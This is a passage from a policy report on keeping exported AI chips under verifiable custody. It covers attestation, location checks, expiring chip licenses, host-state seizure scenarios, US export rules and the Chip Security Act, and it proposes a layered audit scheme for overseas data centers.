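With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. Out of 1,000 violations, 55 would escape, compared with 10 if *ρ* were 0.

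Making the layers more independent can help more than improving one of them. If each layer misses 10 percent of diversions and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, improving chip evidence until it misses 5 percent would lower the share that both miss to about 3.8 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 instead would lower it to 1.9 percent.

Remote use can produce this kind of correlation without any technical fault. Suppose 5 of every 100 violations are remote use that neither layer can detect, and each layer also misses 5 of the other 95 at random. Each layer then misses 10 percent of violations, and about 5.3 percent escape both layers. Nearly all of those are remote use, so better attestation would barely reduce the combined figure.

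Other correlations come from how a government sets the system up. Nvidia's fleet agent runs on the operator's servers, and the same administrators may maintain the asset database. An administrator could delete a chip from the database and remove its server from the fleet service on the same day. He couldn't forge a signature, but if the verifier's list of expected chips came from the machines enrolled in the service, he wouldn't have to, because the chip would disappear from both the database and that list. A registry kept outside the operator prevents this.

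A mistake or conflict of interest at Nvidia could also affect both the attestation results and the site visits. In the Megaspeed affair, Nvidia earned money from the sales, inspected the customer and announced the result. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at a hearing that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had lied about counting every chip "unless he counted with his eyes closed" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her accusation goes beyond the public evidence, but Nvidia could answer it more easily if BIS had counted the chips too.

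An intruder who controlled the operator's network could also undermine both layers by altering the inventory, erasing camera footage and blocking challenges to the missing chips. If the landmark servers ran in the operator's own cloud, the intruder might also reach them and fake their measurements. Renting landmarks from several unrelated companies would reduce this risk.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from people unconnected to the operator or the checks, as with the loan documents in Shanghai. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Unprotected monitoring software revealed each chip's unique identifier. Lava cautioned that the traffic might only have passed through China and that its finding did not establish a violation. But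 if BIS had a registry that included those identifiers, it could have looked up where each chip was supposed to be and asked its operator for a signed reply.

### Who has a motive

A common reply is that large customers have too much to lose. Huang argued in May 2025 that buyers monitor themselves carefully because they want to keep buying Nvidia's technology.

A company like Microsoft has a strong incentive not to misreport deliberately. CNN reports that a blacklisted Chinese university paid $250,000 for four H200s in October 2026, or $62,500 each. At that price, 2,000 stolen chips would bring in $125 million, less than a tenth of what Microsoft invested in G42, and the company would risk criminal charges and its future export licenses. Smaller operators abroad have less to lose, so their incentive is weaker.

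It is also weaker for remote use, even at a large company, because the customer pays ordinary rent and looks like any other on paper. A board would be unlikely to approve a plan to serve a barred customer, but a sales team with a target to meet might avoid asking who is behind a profitable account.

The argument is weakest for individuals. The two technicians who stole ten H200s could get up to $625,000 for them at the same price, less whatever the middlemen took, and the export licenses they put at risk aren't theirs. The same goes for guards, repair contractors and recyclers, who may work for a different company. Even senior people don't always share their employer's interest in obeying the law. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder, while the company says it was a victim.

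A large US cloud company therefore has good reason to want evidence from its chips, since the people most likely to divert them would be stealing from the company. Nvidia's new attestation requirement doesn't apply to such companies, but they could send the daily challenges from headquarters without waiting for a rule.

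## What remains when the host state takes over the facility

In a host-state takeover, the host state gains control of the facility by legal order, pressure or force. Operator custody protects poorly against this, because the guards work for a company and can't hold off an army. The host state also commands the police, so it may not need to hide what it is doing, whereas a manager who sells chips on the side has to hide from his employer and the police.

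There appears to be no public case of a government seizing a foreign company's AI data center. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* considers what Gulf states might do if they thought Washington was breaking its side of the chip deals announced in May 2025, or if AI became so important that they wanted more control. They could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. The deals would reportedly let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, four fifths of them for US companies operating there. The prospect of future deliveries discourages seizure, since a state that seized 100,000 chips would probably receive no more. It would no longer do so if Washington had already stopped deliveries.

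### Orders, pressure, seizure and war

The mildest kind of takeover is a lawful order to the operator. Brookings points out that even close allies may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A ministry might order Microsoft to reserve 10,000 GPUs for a national project. The staff and firmware would stay the same, and every chip would keep signing valid replies from the right place. BIS would learn of the order only if the operator told it, and the order might forbid that.

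A treaty can restrict such orders. Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data center since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's approval, according to EnterpriseAM. A similar "data embassy" would give an American operator grounds to refuse a ministry's order, but the protection would depend on the host state's willingness to honor the treaty.

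The host state can quietly pressure local staff without leaving a written record. An official might visit an engineer whose family lives in the city and ask for an administrator's password. Headquarters may never find out, and the chips would show no sign of it. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) reports that the US license for the Microsoft-run site in the UAE restricts access by people from embargoed countries or blacklisted organizations. That restriction doesn't address pressure from the host state on its own residents. The operator can reduce the danger by requiring an administrator in another country to approve sensitive actions.

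In an open seizure, soldiers or officials take over the building and dismiss or replace the staff. Everyone soon knows about it, so the main question is how much the new holder can do with the chips.

The operator and the host state can also both lose a site in a war, if missiles destroy it or an invading army captures it. Outsiders may not know for weeks which chips were destroyed and which were captured.

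### Precedents from other industries

Governments have often taken control of foreign companies' property. In 2007, Venezuela ordered foreign oil companies in the Orinoco Belt to give its state oil company majority control of their projects. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and the state took over their stakes. An oil project, like a data center, is too big for its owner to remove. But an oil field needs years of skilled work and new investment to keep producing, while someone who seizes a data center can use its computing power within weeks if they have capable engineers, or remove the chips and sell them.

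Russia's takeover of Baltika, a brewer owned by Denmark's Carlsberg, shows how a state can put pressure on staff. In July 2023, a presidential decree placed Baltika under the temporary management of Russia's state property agency. Carlsberg then ended Baltika's licenses to make its brands, and in November Russian authorities detained two Baltika executives in the dispute that followed. Ending the licenses couldn't shut down the breweries. Revoking an export license likewise can't shut down the chips, because they don't need the license to run.

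Western governments sometimes take control too. In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law that gave it a veto over important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in Nijmegen. It suspended the order that November. The case resembles a lawful order to a data center operator, since ministers gained power over the company without sending anyone into its factories.

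The closest parallel to the capture of a chip facility in war is the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, although the Ukrainian state owns it. Russian troops seized the plant in March 2022, and Ukrainian staff kept running it under Russian guard. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept inspectors there since September 2022, who can report on the plant's condition but can't return it to Ukraine.

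### After the soldiers arrive

Suppose a host state seizes a site where a US cloud company runs 100,000 AI chips. In the first hours, the company's headquarters may still be connected to the site and able to lock the administrators' accounts, delete the keys to stored data and shut down the servers. These steps are worth taking, but the host state can disconnect the site, wipe the servers and install new software without anyone's permission. That could take a capable team days or weeks.

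The new holder also decides whether the chips keep responding to the verifier. If it leaves them connected, their replies will look normal, because the device keys are the same and the reply times still place the unmoved chips within the right distance of the landmark servers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that shut down or limit their functions when they enter an unauthorized area. That could deter smuggling, but seizing the chips without moving them would not trigger these restrictions.

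Attestation would reveal any change to the firmware, but the host state has little reason to change it, since the official firmware will run the state's programs. If the state cuts the network, all 100,000 chips stop replying at once, but a broken cable could have the same effect.

Attestation and location checks can help detect that someone else controls the chips, but they don't prevent that party from using them, because a chip that fails the checks keeps computing.

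After a takeover, the host state has time to work undisturbed on extracting device keys. A shortage of spare parts wouldn't soon stop it from using the chips. At the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate measured in Illinois, about 450 of 100,000 chips would need replacing each year. Pumps and power equipment might cause more trouble, but the state could still complete a large training run, which takes only a few months.

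### A permission that runs out

An expiring authorization is a signed permission that a chip needs to run at full performance and that lapses unless renewed. Researchers usually call the idea offline licensing. The government can stop renewing the permission instead of sending a shut-off signal, which might never reach a chip in a disconnected building.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that might work on existing chips after a firmware update.

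1. The regulator signs a small file, the license, for one particular chip. It contains a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware is genuine and looks for a license in its memory.
3. The chip confirms that the license names it, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
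4. It records the license number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 2 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a data center GPU, the license would last a little under six days.

Other versions measure or enforce the limit differently. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the allowance could cover a set number of calculations or memory transfers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2024 RAND proposal in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers unlock processor features.

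After a seizure, the host state can use whatever allowance is left. That amount is calculated in the same way as a customer's total use, with the time left on the license as the active time.

If each of the 100,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations per second and the new holder runs them at 40 percent of capacity, together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

| Time left, or state of the license | Operations available |
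|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Expired, running at 1 percent for 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 |

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk. The seized site could perform that many operations in about three days. If the state seized the site on a random day, half the allowance would be left on average, but a state that planned ahead would act just after a renewal.

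Shorter license periods reduce the loss, but existing chips may not support them. Petrie suggests that a chip record each used license by permanently burning a fuse, and he estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. At one fuse per license, five years of renewals would take about 60 fuses if monthly and about 260 if weekly. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a fresh random number each time and accept only a license that matches it. This saves the fuses but makes the chip depend more on a working connection.

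Stockpiled licenses are a bigger danger. The licenses in the firmware design have no expiry date, so an operator could store a year's supply to avoid interruptions. If the host state then seized the facility, it would get licenses for about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before it issues more.

A chip loses the rest of a partly used allowance when it switches off. If the operator had stored no spare licenses, departing staff could therefore disable the whole site by turning off the electricity, which would be far more useful than locking the administrators' accounts.

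### Whether a state could break the lock

The firmware version has no special protection against physical attack. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That argument is fair for smugglers but much weaker for a government that holds all the chips in one building and can put a national laboratory to work on them. The government could also refuse all further updates, which would let it indefinitely exploit any flaw researchers later found in the installed firmware.

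*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that builds the lock into the silicon. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks each perform a minor but essential task and stop working if their authorization runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's area. In the main version, the blocks contain only a public key, so there is no secret to steal from the chip.

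Even this design is primarily meant to stop a secret, billion-dollar project by a non-state group. A host-state takeover would give a state physical access to the chips, and Petrie calls defense against that the "ambitious" threat model.

The chips now in the Gulf don't have such a lock. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware prototype would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment might be possible within a year. He thought the work would probably be simpler than adding the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia put on some GPUs in 2021. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. But in April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development, his category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. He cited an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop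 on-chip controls, and that the controls would take another four years to become widespread.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Petrie's short timetable is for a minimal firmware lock, while the hardware lock would take years even with Nvidia's cooperation. For the firmware lock, getting that cooperation may be harder than the engineering. In the meantime, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

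Ansari argues that governance hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, not prevent it. That standard makes sense for an operator that wants to keep its export license. It makes less sense for a state that has openly seized the site, because that state has already accepted being detected.

### Protecting the model weights

Any model weights stored in the facility may be more valuable than the chips. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a one-terabyte disk. Even if a government eventually recovered the seized chips, it could never be sure it had recovered every copy of the weights.

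Encryption can protect stored weights if the decryption key stays outside the host state. The developer keeps only encrypted files at the site and holds the key on a server in the United States. Before loading the model, the machines at the site send the server a fresh attestation. The server checks it and releases the key into a protected area of memory that the site's administrators aren't supposed to be able to read. After a seizure, the server stops releasing the key, and the new holder can't decrypt the stored files. War on the Rocks proposes keeping the weights of the most advanced models in secure hardware of this kind, with a log of every access for US auditors.

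A model that is already running is vulnerable because the chips need the decrypted weights to do their calculations, so a copy stays in memory while the power is on. The new holder could keep querying the model and try to extract the weights. The protected area may not withstand such an attempt, since researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from the server processors it depends on. Ansari adds that the GPU protections then available didn't cover jobs spread across several GPUs, which large models require, though Nvidia had promised broader support in a later generation.

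Turning off the power also helps here, because it clears the weights from memory and the machines must then request the key again. But the new holder could still use the chips to run freely available models or train its own. The safest course for a developer is to keep its most valuable weights out of countries where it fears a seizure. Brookings similarly asks which assets and workloads belong in which jurisdictions.

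### Arguments over the off-switch

Nvidia opposes any remote shut-off. In 2025, China's internet regulator claimed that Nvidia's H20 chip contained a backdoor that could act as a remote kill switch, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied it and, in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

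Reber's main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It let the government read the encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' trust. Reber also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and he lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use Nvidia's GPUs.

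Part of this argument doesn't apply to the proposal. An expiring authorization would be public, and it wouldn't give the government access to anyone's data. A rule could cover only large data centers abroad and exempt hospital scanners. Some car lenders do install devices that can immobilize a vehicle when the buyer stops paying, and buyers accept these devices because they might not get the loan otherwise. A foreign operator might accept an expiring authorization for the same reason.

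Reber's point about a single point of failure is much stronger. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licenses, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Backups in several places protect against loss, but each one gives a thief another target. Requiring several parties to sign each license makes theft harder, but more organizations then have to be available and willing to sign whenever a license needs renewal.

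Host states object to an off-switch because it would extend their dependence on the United States from future chips to machines they have already paid for. An Emirati hospital or ministry that ran its services on those machines could lose access to them over an unrelated dispute between governments. Ansari considers this the principal objection to remote disablement and expects many states to find such a concentration of power unacceptable.

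Host states could look for another supplier. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes China as a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with less advanced technology but looser export rules. In 2025, switching to Chinese chips at scale would have been hard. Just Security expected China's leading producer to make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, probably fewer than Chinese customers wanted, and the first planned deployment abroad involved only 3,000. If Chinese production grows, the threat to switch will become more credible, and the United States may find it harder to insist on an off-switch.

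Shared control could reassure host states. Suppose the United States, the host state and a third country each held a signing key, and any two could renew the licenses. The United States would then need another keyholder's agreement to shut down the chips, as would the host state to keep them running after a seizure. The third country would have the deciding vote in a crisis, so both sides would need to trust it. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed such arrangements only in outline.

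### What happened to Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The Iranian drone strikes of March 1, 2026 are a useful test of both detection and renewal. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon Web Services' (AWS) UAE region. The zones are physically separate data centers, and Amazon had designed the region to survive the loss of one zone. In Bahrain, a nearby explosion took another zone offline. Ride-hailing and payment companies and several large Emirati banks reported disruptions.

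Physical damage can take a site offline for a long time. In September, AWS said it couldn't restore data stored only in one of its UAE zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. By then, cruise missiles had also hit AWS's Bahrain site. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that customer data was permanently lost in both countries.

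Had those halls contained thousands of registered AI chips, a verifier in Washington would have stopped receiving signals from them in the early hours of the morning. A seizure followed by a network cut would have looked the same. The operator could have explained what happened, and AWS did publish status updates. Custody was useful here because the operator still had staff in the region and the host state wasn't its enemy. Under a rule that treated every unresponsive chip as stolen, the verifier would have wrongly accused the operator after its buildings were bombed.

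Expiring authorizations would also have complicated the restart. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reports that power was cut because of the fire risk and that AWS then had to wait for permission to restore it. Under Petrie's hardware design, a chip's allowance is zero whenever it powers on, so every undamaged chip would have needed a new license before doing any work, and those licenses might have had to be sent over damaged networks.

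Petrie recommends licenses that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. The amount of data is manageable, at about 1.6 gigabytes per renewal for 100,000 chips, if each chip has 1,000 security blocks and each block sends a 16-byte random number. Longer licenses would help when a cable breaks, but not when the power fails. Chips that kept their allowance through a power cut would recover more easily after an attack, but departing staff could not disable a seized site by switching off the electricity.

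BIS would also have to decide whether to renew licenses for an ally under attack. Refusing could deprive the ally's hospitals and armed forces of computing power when they needed it most, but a month-long license could benefit an invader who captured the site a week later. If BIS instead issued one-day emergency licenses, and renewed them only after the operator's staff confirmed that they still controlled the building, a mistaken renewal at a site of 100,000 chips would give the invader at most about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

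## Rules and proposals that require custody, chip evidence or both

As of early December 2026, no published US rule appears to require chip evidence from a data center that a trusted American company runs abroad. The rules in force rely on company reports, customer checks and lists of approved firms. Individual approvals may go further, but their terms are mostly secret. Congress is close to passing a bill that would require some way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department accept audits instead of signals from the chips.

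### Rules that rely on the operator

In 2024, BIS created the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, which let an approved foreign data center receive chips without a new license for each shipment. In return, the operator had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. BIS abolished this authorization in November 2026 but kept the general validated end-user program, according to National Law Review.

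According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, BIS eased its controls on the UAE on July 10, 2026. It let eight US companies and, for now, G42 receive chips without a license, and it made licenses easier for everyone else to get. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS reviews other applications for the UAE under a presumption of approval, meaning it expects to grant them unless it finds a reason not to. A shipment needs no license only if the final recipient and all the end users are on BIS's list of approved companies.

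The UAE arrangement therefore depends on BIS's judgment of particular companies. Legal 500's description mentions no requirement for listed companies to supply evidence from their chips. BIS could remove a company it no longer trusted from the list, but that would affect only later shipments.

The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. BIS will decide applications case by case, partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls and works with BIS. BIS also threatens to penalize countries that tolerate evasion. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system among the possible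 penalties.

A shipment is exempt from this new license requirement if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, as long as BIS receives monthly reports. Katten puts the reporting duty on the recipients in its list of key points but on the exporter in its fuller explanation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also assigns it to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. An operator that exports its own chips, as Microsoft does to the UAE, would write the reports itself.

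### What the monthly reports contain

Suppose a server builder ships 20,000 GPUs to an American cloud company's data center in Johor, Malaysia, in March 2027. By the first business day of April, the builder must tell BIS who took part in the transaction, who their ultimate parents are, where the chips went, and who else will use them. According to National Law Review, the report must also give the export classification, product name, stock code, processing performance, quantity and date.

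BIS would then know that a certain company had received 20,000 chips of a certain model. National Law Review's list of what the report must contain doesn't include serial numbers, device identities or signed replies, so BIS wouldn't know which individual chips they were. If 400 chips of the same model later turned up in Shanghai, BIS couldn't tell from the report whether they had come from Johor.

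The reports also cover only transactions, so the builder has nothing more to file about those chips in May. BIS would know less about the current stock in Johor than it would have under the authorization it abolished, which required inventory logs.

BIS could fix this fairly easily, because the rule is interim and open for public comment until January 19, 2027. If the final version required each chip's serial number and certificate identity, the monthly reports could become the start of a chip registry.

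### The customer threshold

The November rule also covers remote use, and American operators have no general exemption from this part. An exporter needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At a site with 20,000 H100s, a restricted customer would exceed the threshold by renting less than 4 percent of the capacity. A hidden customer with 3,000 H100s would have almost four times the threshold amount.

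The control can also apply after delivery. If a data center starts serving restricted customers above the threshold, it needs authorization even though the chips haven't moved. Sites that were already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also covers work done for customers who aren't on the contract. According to Holland & Knight, a Singapore company that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company counts as serving the Chinese company.

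Only the operator's customer files show how much of a site's capacity counts toward the threshold. A company could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its work across several data centers. For example, a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers would have 7,000 in all. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", but these ten would count as linked only if they shared resources and balanced workloads as a unified whole.

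The exception for recommender systems is even harder to check. A Chinese online retailer may rent chips above the threshold if it uses them only to recommend products and someone files the required information with BIS. Attestation can't show whether the retailer is also using the chips to train a language model.

BIS also claims that part of this control isn't new, because an older rule already required a license to export chips to a data center if a restricted company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". If BIS is right, exports for Megaspeed's data centers may have needed a license even before November 2026 when one Chinese customer was using most of the capacity.

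### The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had planned a much broader system. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and sorted countries into tiers. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), it would also have imposed baseline security obligations on validated data centers from January 15, 2026.

The rule also barred cloud companies with the broadest approval from placing more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. Timed replies from the chips would have been well suited to checking this limit, since the verifier would have needed to know only which country each chip was in. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

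### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal for chip evidence is now the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would require checks on exported chips, make chip makers report credible information about possible diversion, and direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

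The committee's text of the Chip Security Act covers more than location tracking, although supporters often describe it as a location-tracking bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. One listed example is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, counts about four options and reads the bill as letting the Commerce Department choose any one of them.

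Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes three options: inspections, company attestations and signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. The company attestations are presumably statements that a company signs about its chips, rather than statements that a chip signs about itself. Under the March text, the Commerce Department could therefore decide that operator custody plus audits is enough for a trusted American company.

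The same text would limit that choice somewhat, because the mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. A scheduled audit that compares stickers with a list would be unlikely to meet that standard. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that thousands of replicas stood in for real servers during such an audit. An audit in which each sampled chip signs a fresh challenge would be much easier to defend as reliable.

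The bill also limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Nvidia's daily attestation should qualify for Blackwell and later chips, since customers already use it. An expiring authorization built into the silicon probably wouldn't qualify.

Rehman objects that the word "periodic" in the committee's version would allow audits on a fixed schedule, which a company could prepare for. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, since the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the main requirement. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027.

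### The defense bill in December

The Chip Security Act is now part of the negotiations over the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a third bill on chipmaking equipment. House and Senate leaders had already approved this. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed only slightly.

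None of them was law at that point. The final text of the defense package had not been published, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for the last half century, so the package is likely to pass. But the White House often seeks changes at this stage, and in 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove another chip export measure from the package.

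Eastland describes the Chip Security Act's requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Inventory monitoring could mean signed replies that an outside auditor collects, or an operator's spreadsheet with an occasional visit. The Commerce Department would probably have to specify which in its rules.

The AI Overwatch Act deals mainly with sales and would bar chip makers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese AI companies remotely using chips in data centers abroad, which BIS began to regulate in November.

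Neither Eastland's account of the two bills nor the passages Rehman quotes from the Chip Security Act mention special treatment for trusted American operators. The Commerce Department could still treat them differently by accepting audits from Microsoft while demanding timed replies from a small Malaysian cloud company. Nvidia made a similar distinction on November 30, when it required its fleet software only for neoclouds outside the United States.

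### Proposals that treat one layer as a substitute

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* notes that location verification has become a leading proposal for strengthening export enforcement. But proposals tend to rely on custody where the government trusts the company holding the chips, and on location verification where it doesn't. For example, the CAIS Action Fund would accept an American company's certification instead of timed challenges at sites without an internet connection.

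Avellar and Grunewald come closer to a layered system, since their methods include both attestation and inspections. But they would reserve the most expensive checks for high-risk exports, and a BIS official would probably rate a Microsoft data center as low risk. Their methods could be applied to American operators, but they don't provide a plan for doing so.

War on the Rocks addresses American-run sites in the Gulf more directly. It proposes secure hardware and access logs, which combine custody with evidence from hardware, but their purpose is to protect model weights. An auditor couldn't tell from the access logs whether other GPUs had been removed from the building.

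Conditional export controls would let a foreign company buy more chips, or get a license faster, if it accepted checks on them. This could work well for a Malaysian company that now needs a license for every purchase. It would give an American company in Malaysia no reason to accept the checks, because the November rule already lets it import chips without a license. To get chip evidence from American companies, BIS would have to make it a condition of that exemption.

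None of these proposals seems to set out who would challenge the chips at a trusted American company's site, how often, or what would happen if some didn't respond.

### A scheme that uses both

Most of the parts of such a system already exist. The following version applies to the data center in Johor, assuming it has 20,000 Blackwell GPUs and a good internet connection. The time limits are illustrative, and BIS would need to adjust them with experience.

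1. Nvidia registers the chips. It sends BIS a file that links each serial number to the identity in the chip's certificate. The exporter attaches the same list to its monthly report, along with the authorized site. The operator confirms delivery, and each chip has to answer its first challenge within 60 days.
2. An independent auditor challenges every chip once a day at an unpredictable time and checks the signatures itself. It also times replies from landmark servers that it doesn't rent from the operator.
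3. Once a month, the auditor compares the replies with the registry, the operator's inventory and Nvidia's record of returned chips. It sends BIS a list of the differences and keeps the original signed replies, so that BIS can check some of them again.
4. BIS inspectors visit twice a year without notice. They choose 300 chips at random from the registry, ask each to sign a new challenge, and look for chips that aren't registered. They also ask to see every chip whose silence the operator hasn't explained.
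5. If a chip is silent for three days, the auditor asks the operator why. After two weeks, the operator has to show the chip or provide Nvidia's confirmation that it came back for repair. After 30 days without either, BIS treats the chip as missing and opens an investigation. When a whole hall goes silent at once, the auditor sends one question about the hall instead of thousands about single chips.
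6. If more than 20 chips are missing, BIS suspends further shipments to the site until the operator accounts for them. It could extend the suspension to the operator's other sites if the evidence pointed to headquarters.

The suspension rule needs an exception for operators that report a theft promptly. Without one, a site manager who found that a technician had stolen 25 GPUs would have a strong reason to keep quiet. BIS could let shipments continue if the operator reported the theft within a few days, handed over the badge records and camera footage, and fixed whatever had allowed it. An operator that kept listing the stolen chips as present would deserve much less leniency.

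BIS should also choose the auditor, even if the operator pays, because an auditor who depends on the operator for next year's contract has a reason to accept weak explanations.

### The added work

The table gives rough estimates for the Johor site. They assume that most repairs can be matched to Nvidia's records automatically and that few chips go more than two weeks without reporting.

| Step | Who does the work | Added burden |
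|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nvidia, exporter and operator | About 5 working days in total, once |
| Daily replies | Auditor and the operator's servers | Mostly automatic |
| Monthly comparison | Auditor | About 12 working days a year |
| Two surprise visits | BIS | About 20 inspector days a year |
| Follow-up of missing chips | Auditor and BIS | About 10 working days a year |
| Suspension | BIS | None in a normal year |

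The estimate for visits allows each of two inspectors five days per trip. Checking 300 chips takes them about a day and a half, and the rest is for travel, preparation and the report. The operator's staff would spend some time escorting inspectors and answering the auditor's questions, but a company that runs a 20,000-chip data center already employs people to track its inventory.

After the first year, BIS and the auditor would together spend about 42 working days a year on each site, roughly a fifth of a full-time job. Fifty such sites, with a million chips in total, would need about ten people, plus managers and the staff who run the landmarks. This would be a real expense for BIS, which is short of money, but small compared with the price of a million AI chips.

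The lost computing time should be even less of a problem. A whole attestation run takes up to about 60 seconds. Even if every GPU stopped work for that minute each day, the site would lose 333 of its 480,000 daily chip-hours, or 0.07 percent, which is the output of about 14 chips.

Visits account for nearly half of the yearly staff time. If BIS wanted to ease the requirements for trusted operators, it could visit them once a year and still require the daily replies, which would save ten inspector days at each site. Exempting these operators from the replies would save very little, and BIS would lose its only regular evidence about the chips that doesn't come from the operator's staff.

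### How BIS could make the scheme binding

A suspension needs a legal basis, and BIS can't withhold a license from a company that doesn't need one. In the five countries covered by the November rule, the simplest way to create that basis would be to add chip identities and daily replies to the exemption's reporting conditions. An American operator that stopped complying would lose the exemption, so its next shipment would need a license.

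In the UAE, BIS could make the same duties a condition of staying on the list of approved companies. Elsewhere, it could write them into individual licenses. If the Chip Security Act passes with its flexible wording, the Commerce Department could name the whole scheme as the required mechanism instead of choosing between audits and signals.

BIS would also have to persuade host states to accept unannounced visits by foreign officials. Malaysia might agree if its own inspectors came along, though each person who knows about a visit in advance makes a leak more likely. To reduce that risk, BIS could tell the Malaysian government which week BIS inspectors might arrive, and name the site on the morning of the visit.

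### Industry objections

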